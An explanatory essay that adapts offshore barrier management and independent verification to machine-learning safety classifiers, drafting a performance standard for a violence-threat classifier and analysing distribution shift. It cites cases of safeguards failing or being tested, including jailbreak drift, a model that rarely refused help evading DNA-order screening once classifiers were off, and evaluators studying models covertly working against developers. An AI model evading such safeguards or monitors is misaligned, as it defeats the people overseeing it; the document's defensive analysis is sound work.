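# Barrier performance standards and verification testing for machine learning safety classifiers that drift

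## How do offshore and process safety keep barriers working?

A safety barrier is a measure that detects a dangerous development, stops it from spreading or limits the harm. Offshore platforms, refineries and chemical plants have many of them, from gas detectors and shutdown valves to firewalls and the crews who answer alarms. Engineers and regulators developed much of their approach to managing these barriers after disasters. Under this approach, each barrier has an owner, regular tests and a performance standard, which sets out verifiable requirements in writing and how to check each one.

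Social media platforms and AI companies depend on a newer kind of barrier, the safety classifier, which is a machine learning model that sorts posts, messages or chatbot prompts into harmful and harmless. A classifier's performance can decline even when nobody changes the classifier itself, a problem practitioners call drift. Users pick up new slang or switch languages, people trying to get past the classifier learn which wordings work, and vendors replace the larger models that some classifiers run on. Whether the offshore discipline can handle a barrier that drifts depends on what its parts are and why each one exists.

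### Functions, elements and requirements

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), a memorandum in which the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (PSA), the offshore regulator now called Havtil, explained the country's rules on barriers. PSA distinguishes barriers from the sound design and operation that prevent problems in a plant. It assumes that some problems will occur anyway, and barriers are there to deal with them.

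A barrier function is the task of a barrier, such as reducing the risk of an explosion. A barrier element is whatever carries out part of that task. Technical elements are equipment and systems, organisational elements are people with defined roles and competence, and operational elements are the actions those people must perform. A performance requirement is a verifiable condition that an element's properties must meet.

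A gas leak shows how technical, organisational and operational elements work together. PSA breaks the function "reduce explosion risk" down into smaller ones, including reducing the duration and size of leaks. That requires detecting the leak, isolating the leaking segment and lowering the pressure in it. When detectors pick up gas, the control system automatically cuts off ignition sources and shuts down production. Relieving the pressure may require a control room operator to press a button, which opens valves and sends the gas through a drum to the flare stack. In that case, the pressure is not relieved if nobody is at the panel, even if the valves are in perfect condition. The panel, valves, drum and stack are technical elements, the operator is an organisational element, and the operator's action is an operational element. PSA summarises this as "who does what with which equipment".

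PSA accepts something as a barrier element only if it has a specific role in carrying out the barrier function and somebody can check how well it performs that role. A written procedure is useful, but PSA does not accept it as a barrier element. Many people in the industry regard anything that might help prevent an accident as a barrier, and PSA objects that this makes it hard to define verifiable requirements.

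One of PSA's examples, on site security, is similar to content moderation. Guards monitor a perimeter through cameras. The requirement for the cameras states which area they cover, how fast an intruder may be moving, and in what conditions, such as darkness, fog or rain, they must still identify that person. The guards must verify an alarm and, where relevant, notify the police within two minutes. Because each requirement specifies the conditions or the time limit along with the task, an inspector could test them by staging an intrusion on a foggy night. PSA also wants operators to know when a barrier cannot work at all, such as when the weather is too rough to launch the boat that picks up a person overboard.

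### Why a barrier can fail unseen

Many barriers are dormant nearly all the time. Safety engineers call an occasion that requires a barrier to act a demand. A dormant barrier can fail long before the next demand, and ordinary operation won't reveal the fault. For example, a relief valve that has stayed shut for eight months looks the same whether or not it would open. If corrosion has seized it, production continues as usual, and the first sign of the fault may be the accident the valve was meant to handle.

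In a proof test, a technician triggers the detector or operates the valve on a schedule to find hidden failures before a real demand occurs. (The mathematics of how often to test, and how much a test can miss, comes later.) PSA treats this testing as part of maintenance, along with preventive maintenance, which keeps safety-critical faults from occurring, and corrective maintenance, which restores the function once a fault has occurred or is developing. PSA also expects someone to look for the cause after a repair so that the same fault doesn't come back.

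In practice, this depends a good deal on record-keeping. *Safety critical elements good repair and condition*, a circular for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the minimum a company should be able to show: which components it tests, how often and by what test, what condition it found them in, and what it did about any faults. The company should also know whether the maintenance itself weakens the barrier and what replaces it in the meantime, for instance while a fire pump is out of service. Some companies told HSE that their maintenance software already held all this, but in HSE's experience it often did not, because the routines did not include the right questions or staff did not record the answers properly. Norwegian results are also mixed. PSA reports that certain facilities fall short of industry standards for selected barrier elements year after year,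 and it traces a considerable share of safety-critical failures to poor maintenance.

Responsibility for a barrier can also be split. PSA describes a safety-critical valve that belongs to one engineering discipline, its instrumentation to a second and the pipeline to a third. Each discipline can look after its own part well while no one has a view of the whole barrier. British law addresses this at the company level by naming a duty holder for each installation, the operator of a production installation or the owner of any other kind. HSE explains in its code of practice, *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations* (2016), that such measures are best made the responsibility of one person. The duty holder answers to the regulator, but still has to decide which team inside the company is responsible for noticing that the valve has started to stick.

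### Two lists of criteria

Norwegian and British practice differ slightly on what a performance standard should cover. Norway's PSA names three properties. Functionality is the effect a barrier has on the course of events, assuming it is present. Integrity is its ability to be in place and intact at all times. Robustness is its ability to withstand situations somewhat different from those it was designed for, and to survive the accident itself.

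The British list is longer. According to the HSE circular, performance standards should be measurable and auditable, and companies may describe them in terms of functionality, survivability, reliability and availability. The Energy Institute, a professional body, adds interactions and dependencies in its guidelines, making the acronym FARSI. Availability is the share of time the barrier is in service, reliability is how likely it is to work when needed, and survivability is whether it can still work after a fire or explosion has begun.

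The two lists cover much the same ground. The middle column below applies each British criterion to an imaginary gas detector.

| British criterion | What it could mean for a gas detector | Nearest Norwegian term |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | It raises the alarm at a set gas concentration within a set time | Functionality |
| Availability | It is in service except during planned calibration | Integrity |
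| Reliability | It responds in a stated share of test releases | Integrity |
| Survivability | It keeps sending a signal after a first explosion nearby | Robustness, in part |
| Interactions and dependencies | It does not share a power supply with the backup detector | A separate requirement of independence |

The Norwegian term "integrity" covers two British terms, and HSE uses the word in a similarly broad way. HSE's *Control systems* defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety function when required, under all stated conditions and within a stated period. PSA's three properties omit independence only because the Norwegian rules cover it elsewhere. In its guideline to the same section of the rules, Havtil explains that a single fault or incident should not be able to impair several important barriers at once.

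Robustness is the PSA term that the five British terms match least well. Survivability covers a barrier's ability to withstand the accident. Robustness also covers circumstances that differ somewhat from those the designers expected, which none of the British terms names directly. This omission may not matter much for a steel valve, since an engineer can usually state the range of pressures and temperatures in advance. But unexpected circumstances are most of the difficulty with a classifier, because its inputs are whatever people choose to write.

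### The British verification scheme

A company that writes its own standards and runs its own tests can deceive itself about both, so Britain uses independent checks. Potter and Holroyd (2017), in *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification*, trace this practice to a certification scheme that the government introduced in 1971, after the drilling rig Sea Gem was lost in the North Sea. The government appointed six bodies to judge whether installations were fit for purpose. After the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform and Lord Cullen's public inquiry, the regulator moved to a system that requires each installation to have an accepted safety case, which is a documented argument that its operator has major hazards under control. Under this system, an independent verifier also examines the barriers. The duty holder appoints the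 verifier and is responsible for the verifier's competence.

The current rules are in the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. They apply to "safety and environmental-critical elements", which are parts of an installation whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent one or limit its effect. The definition explicitly includes computer programmes, so the regime has covered software for years.

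In outline, the duty holder records which elements are critical and invites the verifier's comments on the record. The verifier then draws up a written scheme of examination, alone or with the duty holder, who must note any reservation the verifier expresses. For a production installation, these steps must be finished before the design is complete. The verifier examines the elements, tests them where appropriate, and reports the findings and any remedy. The duty holder must act on the report and keep a note of the action. A schedule to the 2015 Regulations requires the scheme to cover the nature and frequency of testing, the records, and how results reach a suitable level of management. If the safety case changes materially, the change goes back to the verifier. The scheme stays in force for as long as the installation exists.

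Verifiers count as independent only if they have never been responsible for what they examine and nothing else could compromise their objectivity. They must also be sufficiently separate from the management system responsible for the equipment, which would probably rule out even a good engineer from the next office.

The main verification provisions refer to elements that are "suitable" and "in good repair and condition", but not to performance standards. HSE's *Verification that safety critical elements are 'suitable'*, written under the earlier regulations of 2005, links the two by treating an element as suitable if it performs as required, which means that it meets its specified performance standard. Under the same guidance, the verifier needs to look at only enough evidence to be confident that the company's process delivers a sound element. The scheme should also provide for questioning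 the standard itself whenever knowledge, technology or circumstances change, because an element can go on meeting a standard that no longer fits the hazard.

Practitioners call a company's own checks "assurance" and the outside check on them "verification". Step Change in Safety's *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018* (2018) explains this distinction for the British industry. The verifier assesses whether the company's tests can be trusted but does not take over running them.

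The scheme has weaknesses. Potter and Holroyd, who both worked for the regulator, HSE, found that verifiers do not always have an up-to-date "line of sight" from the hazards in the safety case to the barriers against them. A verifier without it can confirm that every listed element meets its standard and still not notice that the list or the standard is wrong. They give the case of Interocean 2, a jack-up rig that sank while under tow between fields at around the time of Piper Alpha. Its stability assessment relied on generic criteria for damage from a ship's impact and did not cover the actual accident, in which the towline parted, cargo shifted and sheared off deck vents, and water could then enter a very large central space.

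### Classifiers as barriers

A classifier gives each item, such as a post, a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the item resembles the harmful examples the model learned from. The platform picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it for removal or human review. This arrangement resembles the safety instrumented systems in HSE's *Functional safety*, where sensors and logic detect a dangerous condition and final elements such as valves bring the plant to a safe state. The model corresponds to the sensor, the threshold to the logic, and removal or a reviewer's decision to the valve.

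The classifier's miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate and raises the false-positive rate. The operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

Researchers often report a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing models but a poor description of a barrier in service. Suppose an upstream change lowers every score by 0.1. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but if the threshold is not changed, harmful items that used to score just above it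 now get through.

Safety classifiers come in three common forms. A text classifier is a model that the platform trains on labelled examples and runs itself. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a larger model, called its backbone. These activations are the intermediate numbers the backbone computes while it processes text. A probe adds little computation if the backbone is already running, but it depends on the backbone staying the same. The third form is a vendor's moderation service, which receives text from the platform over the network and returns scores for categories such as violence or harassment. Like PSA's valve, this form has three owners. The vendor controls the model, an engineering team at the platform sets the threshold, and a policy team decides what counts as a threat.

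The running example is a platform that screens ten million posts a day for threats of violence. The prevalence, or share of posts that are real threats, is 0.1%. When the classifier is working properly, it catches 90% of the threats, a miss rate of 10%, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts. Each day it therefore catches 9,000 threats, misses 1,000, and wrongly flags 99,900 harmless posts.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
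|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless posts | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| All posts | 108,900 | 9,891,100 | 10,000,000 |

About one flagged post in twelve is a real threat, despite a false-positive rate of only 1%, because harmless posts outnumber threats by almost a thousand to one. The true-positive and false-positive rates also only loosely constrain the AUROC, which could be anywhere between 0.891 and 0.999.

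The barrier function is to get threats to somebody who can act on them before they lead to harm. The classifier and the review queue are technical elements, the reviewers are organisational elements, and their decisions to remove a post or call the police are operational elements. Each real threat that arrives is a demand, so the classifier faces 10,000 demands a day, whereas a relief valve may wait months for one. Even so, the classifier's failures can stay just as well hidden. People on the platform usually find out when a valve fails on demand, but a threat that the classifier misses simply appears among nearly ten million other posts. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, a thousand more threats would get through each day, but the number of flagged posts would fall from 108,900 to 107,900, a drop of less than 1% that a reviewer would not notice.

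The most important difference is that even a healthy classifier fails on some demands. A shutdown valve is usually either working or failed. It can also close too slowly or leak a little, but the performance standard limits both, and after a good test the operator expects the valve to close on the next demand. The classifier in the example misses one threat in ten even at its best, so a single miss or catch is little evidence of its condition. If its catch rate slipped from 90% to 70%, it would still catch a single test threat seven times out of ten. Even a test with ten randomly chosen threats does not separate the two conditions well, because the healthy classifier catches eight or fewer about a quarter of the time and the degraded one catches eight or more over a third of the time.

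Human operators are one kind of barrier element in offshore safety that fails some demands even when in good order. HSE's *Control systems* gives operator action a typical failure probability of one in ten per demand, the same as the classifier's miss rate, and one in a hundred at best. PSA therefore relies on repeated drills, training and what real incidents and alarms reveal, rather than verifying people as it verifies valves. That is probably the better model for a classifier, up to a point. An operator who misses an alarm because of tiredness may well catch the same alarm the next day. But a classifier generally gives the same text the same score every time, so wording that got through once will get through again until somebody changes the model or the threshold, and the person who wrote the threat can find such wording by trial and error.

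## What would a performance standard for a classifier have to state?

Requiring at least 95% of the threats classifier's decisions to be correct would not ensure that it catches any threats, because threats make up only 0.1% of posts. A classifier that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. The healthy classifier in the running example catches 9,000 of the 10,000 threats but scores lower, at just under 99%, because it wrongly flags 99,900 harmless posts. A classifier could miss all 10,000 threats, wrongly flag 490,000 harmless posts and still reach 95%.

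A usable performance standard limits the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately, because accuracy combines these two kinds of error even though they have different consequences. It also covers what neither rate measures, such as whether the classifier ran at all. Three HSE inspectors, Bunn, Dunford and Marshall (2025), argue in *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model* that a barrier element without a performance standard has less credibility and may be little more than a "safeguard".

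### A precedent with an adversary

People who write threats, unlike gas, change their behaviour to avoid being detected. Offshore companies have a similar problem with cyberattacks on their control systems. Øien, Jaatun and Thieme, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, worked with the industry on a nine-step method for dealing with it. In *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements* (2025), they use the first five steps to identify the barriers and the last four to set requirements and check them.

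They started from IEC 62443, an international standard for industrial security, and judged 34 of 87 requirements in one part and 28 of 51 in another to be about barriers. Many requirements in such standards only oblige a company to have a measure in place, whereas the Norwegian barrier rules call for requirements on how well the measure works. For instance, IEC 62443 requires policies on installing and maintaining malware protection, which a company could satisfy with software that detects very little. They consider a neighbouring requirement, to test and install new malware signature files "in a timely manner", to be about performance, although an inspector would still want a number of days. Similarly, a platform that promises only to screen every post for threats has made no commitment about how well the screening works.

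Øien and colleagues work through only one requirement with figures, which is that back-ups be 90% reliable. Staff check ten back-ups from the last two weeks. The status is green if at most one has failed, yellow for two to four failures and red for five or more. Øien and colleagues call the example simplified, and ten checks are a weak test of back-ups, just as ten test threats would be a weak test of a classifier. But the rule specifies before the test which results count as an impaired barrier, and a classifier's standard should do the same.

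The example also leaves out the adversary, because most back-ups presumably fail for ordinary technical reasons. The paper has no figure for the share of malware that protection software must catch, which would be the closest equivalent to a classifier's miss rate.

The researchers met many of their difficulties before they got to the numbers. Their definition of a cybersecurity barrier could not separate barriers from other security measures without expert judgement. The method also depends on the published standards containing every relevant barrier. Starting from attack scenarios would not solve this problem, because somebody would then have to show that the list of scenarios was complete. Confidentiality may prevent access to the details of particular facilities, and the companies that had already attempted this work described "long journeys".

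### A draft for the threats classifier

The draft below assumes a platform that relies on the classifier in three languages. Its figures are illustrative, and some are easier to justify than others.

| Criterion | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | In English, Spanish and Arabic, in text and in images of text, it misses at most 13% of threats and wrongly flags at most 1.2% of harmless posts | Recent posts that trained reviewers have labelled |
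| Availability | It returns a valid score for 99.9% of all posts, and a post without a score stays unpublished | A separate count of posts, and test posts on every route |
| Reliability | The miss rate is below the limit with 95% confidence | At most 112 misses among 1,000 recent threats in each language |
| Survivability | It meets the same limits at three times normal traffic, and staff block a newly discovered evasion within four hours | Load tests, drills and authorised attacks |
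| Independence | It shares no model, vendor or off switch with the channel for user reports | A list of shared parts, and tests with each safeguard switched off |
| Human review | A trained reviewer decides on each flagged post within 30 minutes and wrongly dismisses at most 5% of threats | Time records and test posts in the queue |
| Failure | After 113 to 150 misses, the owner repeats the test within a week. After more than 150, the owner lowers the threshold that day and stops expansion | The owner's log, which the verifier checks |

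### Functionality

The standard must define "threat" for a miss rate to be meaningful. Reviewers must consistently label song lyrics, insults between gamers and news reports that quote a threat, because the classifier is measured against their labels. If two trained reviewers often disagree about the same post, part of the measured miss rate comes from their disagreement, so the evidence should include how often they agree.

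The list of languages and formats has the same purpose as PSA's rule that operators must know when the sea is too rough to launch a rescue boat. For a language not on the list, the platform cannot rely on the classifier and needs another safeguard. The limits apply to each language separately because an average could hide poor performance in one of them.

The false-positive limit is the easier of the two to justify. Suppose the review team can handle 130,000 posts a day. About 9,000 of the flagged posts will be real threats, which leaves room for 121,000 wrong flags, or 1.2% of harmless posts. Without this limit, the owner could meet any required miss rate by flagging almost everything. Wrong flags also burden users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false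 positives, while still blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker.

The figure of 13% for misses has no comparable support. In principle it should depend on how much harm the platform will tolerate, but nobody knows what share of missed threats ends in violence. The draft instead takes the healthy classifier's own miss rate of 10% and adds a margin for chance in testing. The figure is therefore a good check for decline, but it doesn't show that a 10% miss rate was acceptable in the first place.

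Grading harms by severity would help a little. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, does this in BioTIER, a set of 542 biology test prompts. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes three tiers: topics that could lead to catastrophe, risky research that should be open to verified scientists, and harmless biology close to the boundary. A platform could similarly set a stricter limit for threats that name a person, place or time than for vague threats.

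### Availability

A classifier cannot catch threats in posts it never scores. If 2% of posts time out and the platform publishes them anyway, the classifier scores only 9,800 of the day's 10,000 threats and catches 8,820. The miss rate in service is then 11.8%, although it would still be 10% in a laboratory test. Empty outputs are worse in one respect, because software may treat a missing score as zero and record the post as harmless. The draft therefore counts timeouts and empty outputs as failures and requires the platform to withhold these posts until it has a score.

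In a much larger failure of this type, Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. The failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the company's disclosure that the cause was a setting for internal use that switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later ran another model over every message people had sent in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards.

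The outcome was fairly reassuring, but nobody could have known that while the classifiers were off. The setting also stopped the logging, so the classifier's own records could not reveal the gap. The total number of posts used to calculate availability must therefore come from another source, such as the system that publishes them. Staff should also test every route, including apps, comments and internal tools, by sending harmless posts that the classifier ought to flag.

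The 99.9% figure is easy to measure but hard to justify. If the unscored 0.1% were a random sample, it would contain about ten threats a day. But an attacker who discovers that very long posts time out can put every threat into that 0.1%. This supports withholding unscored posts more than it supports any particular percentage.

### Reliability

A measured miss rate is an estimate, so the requirement must include a confidence level. If the classifier misses 10 of 100 test threats, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 16%. If it misses 100 of 1,000, that bound falls to about 12%. To meet a required bound of 13%, the classifier can miss at most 112 of 1,000.

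The bound has to be looser than the healthy miss rate of 10%. With a pass mark of 100 misses, a healthy classifier would fail nearly half its tests. With a pass mark of 112, it would fail about one in ten, and a classifier whose miss rate has risen to 15% would almost never pass. Testing in three languages increases the false alarms, because a healthy classifier will fail by chance in at least one language in roughly a quarter of rounds. In the draft, the first response to a narrow failure is therefore another test.

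Each round of testing needs 3,000 recent threats, and covering twenty languages would need 20,000. Reviewers may not find enough in a smaller language, especially since they cannot just collect threats the classifier has already caught. If they do not, the platform has to accept a wider margin for that language or admit it has not verified the barrier. The 95% figure is a convention, and nothing about threats of violence makes it more suitable than 90% or 99%.

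### Survivability

PSA explains that companies normally size a performance requirement for the most serious incident, the one that needs the largest capacity or the fastest response. For the platform, that might be a riot or a disputed election, when people post more and a larger share of the posts are threats. Suppose threats rise tenfold, to 100,000 among ten million posts. A classifier with unchanged error rates would flag 189,000 posts, but the reviewers can handle only 130,000. The classifier would pass its test even though threats remained unread in the queue. Engineers can check the software by replaying recorded traffic at three times the normal speed, but only a drill with the reviewers would reveal the backlog.

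Performance against a coordinated attack is harder to put into numbers. People can keep rewriting a threat until it gets through, so the miss rate depends on how skilled they are and how long they try. A limit such as 30% means little unless the standard also fixes the size of the attacking team and the number of days it has. The draft uses recovery time instead. A red team, which attacks the system with the owner's permission, finds a wording that works, and the verifier times how long staff take to block it. The four-hour limit is still a judgement, but the platform can at least compare it with how fast such wordings have spread in the past, though a quick block does nothing about the threats that have already got through.

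### Independence

The platform's other main safeguard against threats is the button users press to report posts. Evidence that the classifier and the button are independent should start with a list of what they share. They might depend on the same model, vendor or configuration setting, like the setting that disabled both blocking and logging at Anthropic. In the running example they also share reviewers, so a flood of flagged posts would delay user reports too. The draft doesn't forbid shared reviewers, but the list should include them.

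A list will not show whether each safeguard works alone. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that is supposed to refuse dangerous biology requests by itself, while separate classifiers also block them. SecureBio asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them at the same stage. With the full safeguards on, the system blocked every request throughout. A test of only the whole system would therefore have missed that one of its two layers hardly worked. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

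A limit on how often two safeguards miss the same threat would be even better than a ban on their sharing particular parts. But verifying that limit requires a joint test that produces enough shared misses to count, so the ban is easier to verify for now.

### Reviewers and owner

The classifier only passes posts to reviewers, who must then act on them. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 5% of the 9,000 threats that reach them, another 450 get through, and the miss rate of the whole barrier rises from 10% to 14.5%. Standards for this human step are rare even in the offshore industry, where Bunn and colleagues found that most British operators' management systems contain nothing on how to design a performance standard for a human task.

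A white paper by the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors lists six features that a human performance standard should cover: the situation and the goal, who is involved, the competence each person needs, the timing, what counts as success and within what tolerance, and how people will carry out the most critical operations. For a threat, the standard would include who may call the police and what happens if the threat arrives at three in the morning. Not all of these requirements can be expressed as numbers, and PSA accepts qualitative ones. It also warns that attending a course does not always show competence, so how reviewers handle test posts in the queue is better evidence than a training certificate.

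The owner should be one named person with authority over the threshold, the review capacity and the launch of new features. When a vendor supplies the model, the owner cannot control the model but should still be accountable for the result.

### Who could verify it?

A verifier who can only send test posts from outside can check functionality but not availability, because measuring availability requires the platform's internal counts. No outside test would have found the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The verifier therefore needs to be independent of the classifier's team but have access to its systems.

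Arrangements of this kind began in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Such access could extend to classifiers, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) dealt with how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

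OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which say that the first assessments concern "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Apollo Research is studying whether models covertly work against their developers, Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing the internals of models. METR is to examine misbehaviour in a large training run and, under a preliminary agreement, to assess OpenAI's monitors. The monitor assessment comes closest to verifying a barrier, although the hazard there is the company's own model rather than a malicious user. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

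SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra covered misuse safeguards, but it lasted less than three weeks and ended before the release. SecureBio also runs BioTIER regularly from the outside, and those runs continue after release. Most models' scores were steady between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. A verifier who tested only at launch would have missed that change.

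In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants a law that requires embedded evaluators. The evaluators would judge whether a company's risk controls are adequate and "verify that they operate as described" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This is close to the British test of whether an element is suitable and in good condition, and it would plainly cover misuse classifiers.

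### What happens after a failure?

The same essay gives a real example of action taken when classifiers fall short of a standard. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage. The pause is separate from the six-week delay to a training run that Anthropic announced at the same time.

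Two features of the pause would suit any performance standard. The required performance rises with the hazard, so a classifier that was good enough for one model may not be for the next. The action also has real consequences for the developer, since Anthropic had to delay some launches. But the passage gives no miss rate or test, and it doesn't name who decides when the classifiers are good enough. An outsider could confirm that the pause took place but could not tell whether Anthropic had ended it too early.

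A platform can't pause as easily, because posts keep arriving. It can stop expanding into new languages or features, but that doesn't protect existing users. Under the draft, the owner therefore also lowers the threshold after a serious failure, which produces more wrong flags. The owner should test the lower threshold and arrange extra reviewers in advance, because the team can review only about 21,000 more posts than the 108,900 flagged on an ordinary day.

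## How does a classifier lose performance when its inputs change?

The threats used to test a classifier against a performance standard come from posts written in a particular few weeks. If people write differently a year later, the classifier may miss many more threats than it did in the test. This change in writing is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a classifier and the data it now receives.

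### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Let x stand for the content of a post and y for its correct label, 1 for a threat and 0 for a harmless post. Posts arrive from a joint distribution P(x, y), which splits up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(x) describes what people post, and P(y) is the prevalence of threats. P(y | x) is the probability that a given text is a threat, and P(x | y) describes how people word threats or harmless posts. Each standard form of shift changes one of these terms.

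| Form | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | A new game becomes popular and its players' slang fills the site |
| Prior or label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | Threats become ten times as common but read like earlier ones |
| Concept or conditional shift | P(y \| x) | Possibly P(x) | The policy team decides that wishing somebody dead now counts as a threat |

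Covariate shift lowers performance only if the classifier is worse on the kinds of posts that have become more common. Concept shift can make a correct decision wrong even though the text and its score have not changed.

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the same three forms in *DriftGuard*, but usage varies. For instance, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. The forms also tend to occur together. A disputed election, for example, brings both more threats and new vocabulary.

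Some concept shift comes from ordinary changes in meaning. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, give the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how innocuous material comes to promote eating disorders after a cultural event.

A platform can also cause concept shift overnight by rewriting its rules. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg has an AI model judge the same statements under 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules, written between 2022 and 2026. If the verdict changes between two versions, the new wording caused the change. The model can misread a rule, though, and its verdicts don't show what moderators removed.

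### When only the prevalence changes

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are real threats. For a prevalence π, a miss rate m and a false-positive rate f, it is:

precision = (1 − m)π / [(1 − m)π + f(1 − π)]

The table applies this to the healthy threats classifier at two levels of prevalence. F1, which researchers often report, is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of threats caught.

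| Ten million posts | 1% are threats | 0.1% are threats |
|---|---|---|
| Threats caught | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Threats missed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |

A team that tests the classifier on a sample with 1% threats will expect about half of flagged posts to be real threats. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, only one in twelve will be. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* calls an unrealistic ratio of harmful to harmless test items "spatial bias". It reports that this bias and a second one, training on data from after the test period, invalidate a large fraction of published detection results.

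The opposite change is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. When threats become ten times as common, reviewers see precision rise from 8% to 48%, while missed threats increase from 1,000 to 10,000 a day.

### What reweighting can repair

If a team knows how its inputs have changed, it can sometimes correct for the change without labelling new data. It gives more weight to old labelled examples of the kinds that have become more common, then chooses a new threshold. Under prior shift, the weight is the new P(y) divided by the old P(y). When prevalence rises from 0.1% to 1%, each threat in the old data counts ten times and each harmless post counts 0.99 times.

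Under covariate shift, each old example is weighted by the new P(x) divided by the old P(x). This works only if the old data contain some examples of what people now post, because new slang has no old examples to weight up. If P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same, every weight equals one, so the correction does nothing to fix the old labels, which are now wrong.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested reweighting on models that route users' requests to the right function of a virtual assistant. Their system acts on a request only when it is confident enough to meet a 90% precision target, and coverage is the share of requests it acts on. To create prior shift, they increased the requests the assistant could not handle to 30% of the total. To create conditional shift, they turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors without changing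 the requests.

| Shift | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | None | 75.3% | Not stated |
| Prior | Reweighting with the true ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Prior | Reweighting with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional, 5% severity | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Conditional, 10% severity | New labels | None, as the system always abstained | 0% |

Reweighting corrected the prior shift only when the team knew the true ratios, which a real platform would not know. With estimated ratios, precision stayed below the target. Even with the true ratios, more than half of the requests received no automatic decision. If a platform with ten million posts a day sent that share to human reviewers, they would receive about 5.5 million posts a day, but the review team in the running example can handle only 130,000.

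The study did not test covariate shift, and it ran these experiments on request routing, not moderation. Prior shift changes the threats classifier's precision but not its miss rate, so correcting for it saves reviewers' time but doesn't catch any threats that the classifier would otherwise miss at the same threshold. Covariate and concept shift, however, can raise the miss rate.

### How quickly do classifiers decline?

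One of the most direct measurements concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts covering February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The speed of this rise is approximate because they simulated when many of the jailbreaks arrived, using votes on a website that listed them.

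Weekly retraining almost eliminated the decline. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while a detector retrained on its own predictions missed 0.3%. Retraining on human labels did no better. The success of retraining a detector on its own predictions depends on attacks changing slowly, because a detector that classifies a new kind of attack as harmless will then train on that error.

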